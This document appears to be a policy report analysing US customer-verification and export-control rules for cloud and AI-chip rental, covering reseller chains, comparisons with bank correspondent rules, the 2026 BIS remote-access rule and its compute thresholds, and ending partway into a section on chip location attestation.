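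The proposal implemented two executive orders. President Trump signed order 13984 in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. According to the order, foreign resellers made this easier. President Biden signed order 14110 in October 2023, partly out of concern about foreigners training large AI models. It required Commerce to make providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks on customers.

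Verification alone would not have barred anyone, so a Chinese university that gave its true name could have kept its account. Commerce could separately have restricted accounts for particular people or countries after finding that they used American clouds for cyberattacks. Verification would mainly have helped investigators, who would have known whom to ask for a customer's name.

### Who and what the rule covered

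The proposal defined an IaaS product as one that provides processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources and lets the customer run software that is "not predefined". The definition included free trials and set no minimum size, so it could cover a $5 account as well as a $15 million one.

The proposed duties covered American providers of "U.S. IaaS products", meaning products owned by an American person or company or operated inside the United States. American resellers counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not.

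These limits would have excluded some of the largest cases. Indosat, an Indonesian company that rents out its own machines in Jakarta, would not have had to check its customers under this rule. Neither would Datasection for its own servers in Japan and Australia. The rule would have fitted the resold AWS accounts better, though its coverage might have depended on whether the reseller's contract was with Amazon's American company or a foreign subsidiary.

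The proposal defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an IaaS account set up to supply some or all of the service to a third party. It defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercised "substantial control" over the customer or who owned or controlled at least 25% of it. Commerce asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

At a company like Megaspeed, the control test might have identified a manager who was not on the board. But a large listed company may have no 25% owner, and the standard checks did not require the name of the customer's ultimate parent.

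### The customer identification program

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. The provider would first have had to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that included anyone located in the United States. If they all were, the remaining duties would not have applied.

For foreign customers, the provider had to collect:

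- the name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the names of the beneficial owners, and the country whose law governs the company
- payment details, an email address and a phone number
- the network addresses used to reach the account, with the time of each access

The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other evidence, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Commerce left the method to the provider and decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought that would be unduly burdensome. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

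The provider had to pass similar duties down to foreign resellers by contract, and it could deal only with those that ran their own identification programs. Each year it had to certify those programs to Commerce and list all its foreign resellers. If it had evidence that a reseller was failing to run its program, it had to take steps to close the account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

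Under this arrangement, the reseller would normally have kept its customers' names. Commerce and the provider would each have had only a description of how the reseller checked customers. That might have been enough for an investigator who already suspected a particular server and had time to ask for the customer's name, but it would have been much less useful for noticing in advance that one developer was renting through five resellers.

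AI training was the exception. A provider would have had to report to Commerce within 15 days if it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and its ultimate beneficial owners, and given the expected dates, the type of chip and the estimated number of operations. Foreign resellers would have had to send the same report to the provider, which would have forwarded it to Commerce. The provider and Commerce would then have learned the end user's name, but only if the reseller knew what its customer was doing and was willing to report it.

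Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later rules, but it defined "knowledge" broadly. The term included awareness of a high probability, and officials could infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts.

Violations would have carried a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $10 million rental, the maximum would have been $20 million. Willful violations could have brought a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. In practice, the American provider would have faced most of this risk, since a reseller abroad is harder to prosecute. The reseller's main risk would have been losing its supply of computing power.

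### A customer behind two resellers

Suppose an American cloud provider sells to a reseller in Singapore, which sells to a second reseller in Malaysia, which sells to a developer in China. The American provider must verify the Singapore company and ensure that it runs an identification program. The Singapore company must verify the Malaysian one, which is its customer. Parts of the proposal differ on whether anyone must verify the developer.

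In its introduction to the rule, the Department of Commerce described a foreign reseller as someone with an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider". The Malaysian company has no such account, because it bought from Singapore. But the definition in the regulation itself requires only an IaaS account, which the Malaysian company has, and doesn't specify who must supply it.

| Party | If a reseller needs an account with an American provider | If any IaaS account is enough |
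|---|---|---|
| Singapore reseller | The American cloud verifies it and ensures that it has a program | The same |
| Malaysian reseller | The Singapore reseller verifies it as a customer | The same, and the American cloud must ensure that it has a program |
| Chinese developer | Nobody has a clear duty to verify it | The Malaysian reseller verifies it |

The broader reading seems closer to the rule's purpose. The proposal covered providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to sell their products, and order 13984 mentions sub-lessees. But that reading would have made the American cloud provider responsible for a company it might never have heard of. The provider could have met that duty only by making the Singapore reseller disclose its own resellers and impose the same terms on them, and the proposal did not explicitly require this.

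The proposal is also inconsistent about which standards foreign resellers' programs must meet. One paragraph lists the standards for verification, recordkeeping and periodic review. A later one omits periodic review and instead lists the paragraph about foreign resellers. That could suggest that each reseller must supervise the next, but the paragraph about foreign resellers addresses only American providers, so the mismatch looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate policy.

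The problem would largely disappear if the first reseller were American. That reseller would itself count as a provider, so the Malaysian company would be its foreign reseller under either definition and would have to verify the developer. The rule would therefore have reached further down a chain that began with two American companies than one in which the first American company sold directly to a foreign one.

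A final rule could have fixed this by requiring every reseller to impose the same duties on any reseller it supplies. It could also have let providers forbid second-tier resellers unless the providers register those resellers' customers themselves. Microsoft similarly requires the larger partner in a two-tier chain to add each new customer.

### Status in December 2026

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign of a final version since then.

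The proposal lost part of its legal basis on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked order 14110, which contained the explicit instructions on foreign resellers' checks and AI training reports. Order 13984, from his first term, was not revoked with it and still supports verifying foreign customers. Commerce might be able to justify the reseller duties under order 13984 too, since that order covers sub-lessees, but it would probably have to rewrite its explanation. Meanwhile, BIS has turned to export controls on the chips themselves.

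### What commenters said about resale

Trade groups raised the most relevant objections. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, data-center and web-hosting companies, wrote that the owner of the infrastructure may have no reason to hold an end customer's contact or payment details. The reseller deals with the customer and guards its customer list, because an infrastructure owner that knew the names could try to sell to those customers directly. The coalition warned of "significant commercial harm" if resellers had to hand over the information.

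This objection applies more to the training reports than to the ordinary checks, which seem to have let resellers keep their customers' names to themselves. If commercial secrecy is the main obstacle, a reseller could give the names to a regulator or an independent auditor instead of its supplier.

The coalition also wanted reseller accounts to include only service bought for resale with the provider's express permission. That would be fairer to a provider that doesn't know its customer is reselling. But it would exclude a tenant who secretly sublets a cluster, the case in which the provider is most likely to have the wrong name for the cluster's user.

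BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, argued that providers cannot see into a reseller's environment and so cannot judge whether the reseller is making a good-faith effort to prevent misuse. It therefore wanted Commerce to drop the duty to close accounts. Good faith is hard to assess from outside, but a provider could still ask a reseller for the verification records of 20 randomly chosen customers and check whether those records exist.

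BSA suggested that foreign customers who use very large amounts of computing power to train AI report directly to the US government. The provider would only check that the customer had reported. This would get around resellers' reluctance to share customers' names, but a customer hiding behind a reseller is unlikely to report itself.

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) pointed out that foreign resellers would have to collect personal data even when the customer and the servers were both outside the United States. Foreign governments might then demand the data, including data on dissidents and journalists.

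Civil-liberties objections focused on what the government would receive. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) argued that the training reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law under which the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain customer records from a cloud company. BSA made the same argument. The center also objected to keeping so much personal data for two years and warned that the records would attract attackers, but it did not think the recordkeeping duties were illegal. If the center is right about the training reports, which would have passed customers' names up the chain, they were also the part of the rule most likely to fail in court.

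Several commenters doubted that the checks would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the checks depended on malicious actors telling the truth about their identity, nationality and location. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse. These criticisms are mainly about hackers, who can use a stolen identity for a few days and discard it. A company renting thousands of chips for three years has to sign contracts, pay large bills and deal with support staff, so it would find a false identity much harder to maintain.

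Estimates of the cost differed widely. The Department of Commerce expected each new account to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on a single customer review. Neither figure is a good estimate for a typical cloud customer, because bank reviews can be far more elaborate than an identity check, and 20 minutes seems too short to trace the owners of a foreign company.

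Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers had that information. The annual lists would at least have given Commerce the number.

### What a provider can infer from usage

In their December 2023 comment, Heim and Egan had proposed that providers use billing data to find customers large enough to deserve closer scrutiny. This is useful where there are resellers, because the provider meters the chips itself and does not depend on the reseller to report how much compute was used.

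Heim and Egan's example of a training run of 10^26 operations implies roughly 1.4 × 10^18 operations per H100 chip-hour. At that rate, a reseller's account that used 1,000 H100s continuously for 30 days (720,000 chip-hours) would run about 10^24 operations, 1% of the total in the example. This assumes the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, so the true figure could be at most 2.5 times higher.

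The invoice alone does not show whether those 1,000 chips served one developer or a hundred small customers. The provider may be able to tell from the traffic between the chips. Chips training one model together have to exchange data regularly, while chips used by unrelated customers do not need to communicate with each other. Training also tends to keep chips busy around the clock for weeks, while demand for a chatbot usually varies with the time of day where its users are.

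The trade groups were more pessimistic. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers have no means to monitor customers' workloads, and BSA said that they cannot technically distinguish the purposes of large jobs. Both are probably right that a provider cannot tell what a model is for, particularly if the customer uses confidential computing. But a provider needs much of the data on the number of chips, the hours used and the traffic between machines to run its network and bill its customers.

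A provider can therefore infer from usage that there is probably one large user behind a reseller, but not who that user is. The login addresses that the rule required might help if users connect directly, but if they connect through the reseller's servers, the provider may see only the reseller's address.

It would be sensible for providers to let resellers keep their small customers' names private, and to ask questions when usage passes a limit. If a reseller refused to say who was using 1,000 connected chips, the provider could suspend the account. Under the proposal's definition of knowledge, a provider that saw such usage and deliberately didn't ask about it might also have been liable for failing to report it. A developer could stay under the limit by dividing its work among several resellers, although a provider that supplied all of them might notice that their chips were exchanging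 data.

### How banks treat their customers' customers

ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) traces customer verification to anti-money-laundering laws that make banks verify who their customers are. Commerce also borrowed some of the language of US bank rules, which already required banks to have "customer identification programs" and to form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity.

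Banks have their own version of resale, called correspondent banking. A small bank in Kenya, for example, may have no branch in the United States, so it opens an account with an American bank and sends its customers' dollar payments through it. The American bank is the correspondent, and the Kenyan bank is the respondent. The people making the payments are customers of the respondent only. If a third bank sends its own customers' payments through the Kenyan bank's account, the arrangement is called nesting, and the third bank closely resembles a second reseller.

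Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, requires the American bank to assess the respondent, but US law does not generally require it to identify the respondent's customers. The bank has to consider the respondent's business, its record on money laundering, the supervision in its home country and the purpose of the account. It then has to check periodically whether the payments match what the bank was told to expect.

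The requirements are stricter for certain high-risk foreign banks. The American bank must find out whether the respondent provides accounts to other foreign banks and, if so, take reasonable steps to assess the risk, which may include identifying those banks. The 2024 cloud proposal had no such explicit rule on a second tier.

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, took a similar position in its 2016 guidance on correspondent banking. It said that banks do not have to check their customers' customers. They should monitor the payments and ask the respondent about any unusual transaction, and perhaps about the customer behind it. If the respondent's customers can use the correspondent account directly, the correspondent must also be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can provide the information on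 request.

Direct use is the better comparison for cloud resale because the end user normally logs in to the provider's machines. By that standard, a provider would need good reason to believe that the reseller could supply any end user's name, but it would not need every name in advance.

The task force issued the guidance partly because banks had begun closing correspondent accounts in whole regions to avoid fines. Cloud providers facing penalties for their resellers' failures might do the same, dropping small resellers in poorer countries first. Those resellers' customers would then have to find another supplier, possibly one with weaker checks.

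Enforcement against banks has exposed a weakness that matters for cloud resale. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion in a case in which Mexican drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American bank. That bank had not properly checked other companies in the HSBC group. A cloud provider could make the same mistake with a foreign subsidiary that it assumes is safe.

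The second weakness is that a respondent can lie. In 2022 Danske Bank pleaded guilty to defrauding American banks and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. Its Estonian branch had moved some $160 billion through those banks for customers from outside Estonia, and Danske had misled them about those customers and its own controls. The American banks' checks relied on Danske's answers, and the fraud ran for years before prosecutors dealt with it.

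### Where the comparison with banking fails

Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, wrote that it would be surprising if such intricate procedures could be transferred in full from one industry to another. The biggest difference is probably supervision. A respondent bank needs a license, and a regulator in its own country examines it. Usually, a cloud reseller needs no license to resell and no regulator examines its customer records. An American provider assessing a company like NowNaw would therefore have no regulator's review to rely on.

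Payments also carry names. US rules require banks to pass on the sender's name with transfers of $3,000 or more, so a correspondent bank can check it against a sanctions list even though the sender is not its customer. Some banks have deliberately removed the names. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to hiding the involvement of sanctioned clients, partly by omitting their names from payment messages, and paid almost $9 billion. Rented computing has no equivalent field, so a provider would have to create one, for instance by making resellers attach a verified customer number to each large job.

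American banks must report suspicious activity to the government, and the law protects them from lawsuits when they do. But a cloud company that volunteers customer records to the government may violate the Stored Communications Act. Congress would probably have to change the law before cloud monitoring could work like bank monitoring.

Cloud providers have more time than banks to act on a suspicion, because a large training run takes weeks while a payment can go through in seconds. A provider that becomes suspicious on the tenth day can still cut off access to the chips before the model is finished.

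### An illustration with three hand-offs

In the chain through Singapore and Malaysia, the developer's identity has to pass from the developer to the Malaysian reseller, then to the Singapore reseller, and then to the American cloud. If each hand-off passed on the true identity 90% of the time and failures were independent, the American cloud would get the right name about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The 90% is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate.

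Real failures are not independent. If the Malaysian reseller accepts a forged document, the companies above it will probably copy the same false name. One person may also control two of the links, as with NowNaw and Inno Japan, so one decision to conceal the customer affects both hand-offs. A customer with something to hide can also choose resellers that ask few questions.

If each of the three hand-offs still fails for 10% of customers, the overall success rate can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if the hand-offs fail for entirely different customers, and 90% if they all fail for the same ones. Overlap between the failures therefore raises the average success rate.

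Identification failures can make the check useless if they are concentrated among customers who are evading a restriction. Suppose that 90 of 100 customers are honest and the resellers pass on all their names correctly, but the other 10 are evaders and the resellers get all of their names wrong. The provider has the right name for 90% of its customers but has not identified a single evader. If failures had been independent of each other and unrelated to motive, the provider would have had fewer correct names overall but would have identified about seven of the ten evaders.

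An auditor who samples ordinary accounts could therefore give a reseller an excellent score and still miss the problem. It would be better to focus on the accounts where a false name would be most valuable, such as those with thousands of connected chips, and to get evidence that does not come from the reseller. The provider could speak to the engineers who use the cluster, or ask for proof of who is ultimately paying.

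## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

The rule that BIS put into force on November 19, 2026 applies to the supply of chips, whereas the 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. A company shipping advanced AI chips to a foreign data center now has to consider who will rent them, because it needs a license if the chips are for certain tenants.

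The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the vocabulary changes, so Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, counts as an "advanced SI" chip.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer about how its rules apply, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that a foreign customer could use a controlled program on an American server as long as the customer couldn't download it or receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

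This made sense if export controls were meant to keep goods from leaving the country. But a company training an AI model gets most of what it needs from using chips remotely, although it can't resell rented chips or keep them after the lease.

Under the new rule, BIS still doesn't treat renting out chips as an export in itself, but it now restricts shipping them to data centers that will rent them to certain companies.

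### The January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already begun asking about remote users in a rule on direct sales to China. That rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), ended the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Instead of normally refusing applications, BIS now considers each one on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

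Some of the conditions protect American buyers. Sales to China must not delay orders in the United States, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export.

Two other conditions concern remote access. The buyer must have "rigorous" customer-verification procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote end users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese cloud company that wanted H200s for a data center in Beijing would therefore have to name its Chinese remote users before it received the chips.

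This requirement is stronger than the one proposed in 2024, which would normally have left customers' names with the reseller. But a list made for a license application can't include tenants who sign up later. BIS plans to check the exporters' certifications routinely, though that would be difficult inside China. Its estimate of the paperwork also looks low. BIS expected 100 more applications a year to take 28.3 extra hours in total, or about 17 minutes each, which is hardly enough time for a large cloud company to compile its list of tenants.

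The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. If Alibaba wanted H200s in Hangzhou, BIS would consider the application on its merits, but it would normally refuse the same chips for an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia. A Malaysian company could still buy chips without a license and rent them to that subsidiary, so the rule gave Chinese companies abroad no reason to stop renting.

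### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close the gap more directly by giving BIS power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would do so, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. If the bill became law, BIS could require licenses for remote access and penalize violations, as it does for exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

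The bill would not itself ban any rentals. BIS would first have to determine that the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It could then probably require a license even from a reseller that never owned or shipped a chip.

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, argues that the main US export-control law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, does not explicitly address remote access. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, calls this a "dangerous loophole" that lets adversaries use chips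 they are barred from acquiring.

The Senate has not passed the bill. It referred the House version to its Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it there in August 2026. There is no sign of a vote since then. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if the bill hasn't become law by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

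### What the rule requires

BIS issued the rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule added Section 744.24 to the export regulations. This section requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers servers containing the chips, and related software and technology.

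Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the effect as more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centers. The requirement depends on where the tenant or its parent is headquartered, so a data center in Jakarta may trigger it with one tenant and not with another.

The access can be "direct or indirect", and the computing power can be provided "to or for" the company. "Indirect" covers a tenant that rents through a reseller. "For" could plausibly cover a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf without giving the company a login.

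"Knowledge" has much the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal, so a company can't escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers.

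The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center that serves Indonesian banks later begins providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must get a license. BIS can require this because US export law treats a change in how a controlled item is used within a foreign country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original sale. The chips also remain controlled when they are built into a foreign-made server.

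BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. An exporter that applied to sell H200s to INF Tech in Jakarta would face a presumption of denial, but if it applied to supply them to an Indonesian company that planned to rent them to INF Tech, BIS would consider the application on its merits.

The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS thinks these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run large recommender systems.

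The rule is hard to apply because it depends on what the tenant does with the chips. A data center operator might identify ByteDance as its tenant and still be unable to tell whether a cluster was recommending videos or training a chatbot. Both workloads can run on the same hardware, and some companies now build recommenders with the same kind of neural network that underlies language models. The operator could ask for a description of the work and compare it with the cluster's usage patterns, but the tenant could change its work after the check.

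### The five added countries

A separate provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting colleagues.

Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, but not from the remote-access requirement. They must also file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

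The two provisions would treat new versions of the earlier deals differently:

| New shipment | Remote-access license | Five-country license |
|---|---|---|
| Indosat buys GB200 racks to rent to INF Tech | Required | Required |
| Datasection buys chips for Japan to rent to Tencent through NowNaw | Required if the exporter knows | Not required |
| Oracle installs chips in Malaysia to rent to Tencent | Required if the exporter knows | Exempt, with monthly reports |
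| An American cloud company installs chips in Virginia to rent to Tencent | Not required | Not required |

BIS would see every license application for Indonesia and could ask who the tenants were. It might never see one for Japan, because the exporter first has to recognize that a license is needed. BIS therefore gets an automatic review of arrangements like Indosat's direct contract but depends on private companies in cases like Datasection's, where the chain of companies was harder to see through.

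### How much computing power is significant

The remote-access requirement applies above 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance". Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. About 758 H100s reach the threshold.

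The table gives approximate ratings based on Nvidia's published speeds. Where a chip has different ratings for different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The ratings leave out sparsity, a shortcut that doubles some advertised speeds by skipping zeros.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
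| GB200, per GPU | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A rack of 72 GB200 chips has a TPP of 2,880,000, so just over four racks reach the limit. INF Tech's 32 racks have a TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the limit. Datasection's original order of 5,000 B200s for Osaka would have had a TPP of 180 million, 15 times the limit. The combined order for Osaka and Sydney would have been 45 times the limit, or about 68 times with the B300s that Datasection later planned to use instead.

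Most of the purchases in the Reuters tenders were far below the limit. The exception was USTC's request for 4,000 A100s, which was about 1.7 times the limit. A 64-chip H100 cluster from Runpod would be about 8% of the limit.

A tenant that stays below the limit can still train smaller models and run large ones. At the speed Heim and Egan assumed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete their training run of 10^26 operations, but about 19 days to train a model like Covenant-72B. The same number of H200s could run more than 90 copies of a 671-billion-parameter model. BIS presents the rule as a way to prevent both training and running advanced models, but the limit seems much better suited to preventing large training runs.

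TPP also measures how fast chips can work, not how long anyone uses them. A company that rents 3,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 for a year stays under it despite getting 13 times as many chip-hours.

### Who has to ask about the user behind a reseller

The due-diligence duty falls on exporters and data centers (and on chip foundries, for a different part of the rule). BIS did not name resellers as having their own duty. An exporter therefore has to ask the data center about its tenants, and the data center has to ask a reseller about the reseller's customers. If there is a second reseller, the data center depends on the first to pass the question on.

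The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own identification programs. The 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies' indirect access to significant computing power but leaves the exporter and data center to work out how to detect that access.

In the additional order at Datasection, for example, three companies (Inno Japan, Datasection and NowNaw) stood between the chips' owner and the end customer. Ownership checks on them might have found no Chinese parent. To identify the end customer, the owner would have had to ask each company whom it was buying for.

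The owner would also have had good reason to ask, because a small Tokyo company was spending more than $30 million a month on computing power. An owner that noticed this and chose not to ask could be treated as having known the answer.

If the owner asks and Inno Japan gives a false but convincing answer, the exporter and the owner probably don't have the knowledge that triggers the license requirement. They could then supply the chips without a license and without violating the rule. Inno Japan might be liable for causing a violation or misleading officials, but the Chinese company would have use of the chips in the meantime.

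It is less clear how the rule applies to companies in the middle of the chain. Datasection knew who the end customer was, but it neither exported nor owned the chips in the additional order. It might count as an "other party making the transfer", though that phrase fits a company that hands over equipment better than one that resells access to it. The Remote Access Security Act would help because it would let BIS regulate the access that each company provides.

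The results of the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests can also be disputed in some cases. Suppose a Chinese citizen living in Shanghai personally owns a Singapore company that has its real head office in Singapore and no parent company. Due diligence should reveal the owner, but that may not be enough to require a license. INF Tech is an easier case because its headquarters is in Shanghai, whatever its founder's nationality.

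### Adding up small tenancies

It is not entirely clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese company separately or to all of them together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while the law firm Morrison Foerster describes power provided to "companies". The firm also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which would make most sense if the limit applies to the total. A combined limit seems more likely, since the rule restricts what a data center provides.

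Suppose a reseller rents 1,000 H100s in one data center and gives 100 to each of ten customers. If the limit covers all Chinese customers together, seven of the ten could be Chinese, with 700 chips between them, but an eighth would bring the total to 800 and require a license. If the limit applies to each company separately, all ten could be Chinese.

Under a combined limit, a data center needs the total computing power used by the reseller's Chinese customers, but not necessarily their names. A reseller worried about losing customers to its supplier could report the total each month and let an auditor check the underlying records. That would be difficult on a marketplace such as SF Compute, where the users of a cluster can change within minutes, unless the marketplace checked every user's ultimate parent in advance.

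A standalone data center with fewer than 758 H100s can't exceed the limit even if every tenant is Chinese, but one with 10,000 H100s has to know whether Chinese companies are using about 8% of its capacity.

An operator can't stay under the limit just by dividing a large rental among several buildings. Data centers count together if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. The developer would then have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the limit, while each operator stayed below it.

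The developer could then train one model across the ten sites with a method like DiLoCo. The developer's own software would connect the sites, and it is uncertain whether that makes the data centers "linked". Even if it does, none of the operators would know about the other nine unless the developer told them or a regulator compared their records.

### Chips inside the United States

The rule doesn't cover renting out chips in American data centers. A chip that moves from a factory in Texas to a data center in Virginia has been neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a large cluster in Virginia, unless another restriction applies to that company or its work.

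This leaves Chinese companies free to move some rentals from Malaysia to the United States, though they may not want to. Tan thinks they already avoid American data centers for fear of US intelligence collection. American officials could also investigate and stop such a rental more easily than one in Malaysia. But without the 2024 customer-verification rule, an American cloud company may have no general legal duty to find out who is using its chips through a reseller.

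Congress has considered two bills that address this. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, expects the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items inside the United States. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That could ease companies' worry that such reports violate privacy law, but companies still couldn't report hidden tenants they hadn't noticed.

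### Whether BIS had the authority

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that Congress needs to give BIS power over remote access, which implies that BIS may not have had that power when it issued the rule in November 2026. A company challenging the rule could cite this argument, along with the opinions from 2009 and 2014.

BIS reasonably answers that the rule controls chips, not cloud services. The 2018 law lets it regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items within foreign countries, and it has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. BIS describes the new requirement as "a logical extension" of the license requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. This argument is strong for new shipments and fairly strong when a data center changes how it uses its chips.

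The rule is weaker for rentals that began before it. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". But when an existing service continues, no chips move and their use doesn't change. This may be why BIS threatened future restrictions instead of an immediate fine. That threat gives an operator a strong reason to comply if it needs new chips every year, but less reason if it plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

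A lawsuit would face procedural obstacles too. The 2018 law exempts export rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments first, and from the statute that most challengers use to sue federal agencies. A company could still argue that BIS exceeded the power Congress gave it, but many companies may prefer to negotiate with the agency that decides on their licenses.

### Enforcement and cost

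Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions officials' capacity to enforce the rule, the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. The concern about capacity is well founded, because BIS opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and still hasn't publicly accounted for the company's chips. The agency now also has to review shipments to five more countries and rentals worldwide.

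BIS has some new leverage. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and says it may respond with import restrictions, stricter license requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the threat could encourage Singapore to adopt its own checks. These measures could also penalize honest companies in a country for what a few others do.

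The rule's costs will fall unevenly. Tracing the ultimate parent of a tenant that rents thousands of chips costs little compared with the rent, but doing the same for hundreds of small customers could consume much of a reseller's profit. In the five added countries, a local data center has to wait for a license even to serve a local hospital, while an American competitor in the same country is exempt. BIS can presumably supervise the American company more easily, but the exemption gives American clouds an advantage unrelated to how well they know their tenants.

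Critics have also objected to how the government wrote the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This doesn't affect the rule's legal force, but BIS will have to explain to license applicants what "linked" and "indirect" mean, which may be harder because it didn't write the text.

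BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the limit and the method of adding up computing power as key subjects for comment. No license application under the remote-access provision appears to have become public by early December, and US law generally keeps such applications confidential. The deadline for existing services comes 29 days after comments close, so operators will probably have to apply before BIS has settled how to count their tenants.

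## Chips that prove where they are

BIS's November 2026 rule relies on exporters and data centers to find out who is renting a chip, mostly by asking other companies. With location attestation, the chip itself provides evidence of where it is. If an exporter sent a chip to Malaysia, BIS could check whether it was still there without relying on the buyer's word.

### How a chip shows that it is nearby

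No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the sender. Most proposals use landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A check works like this:

1. A landmark server picks a random number it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends the signature back.
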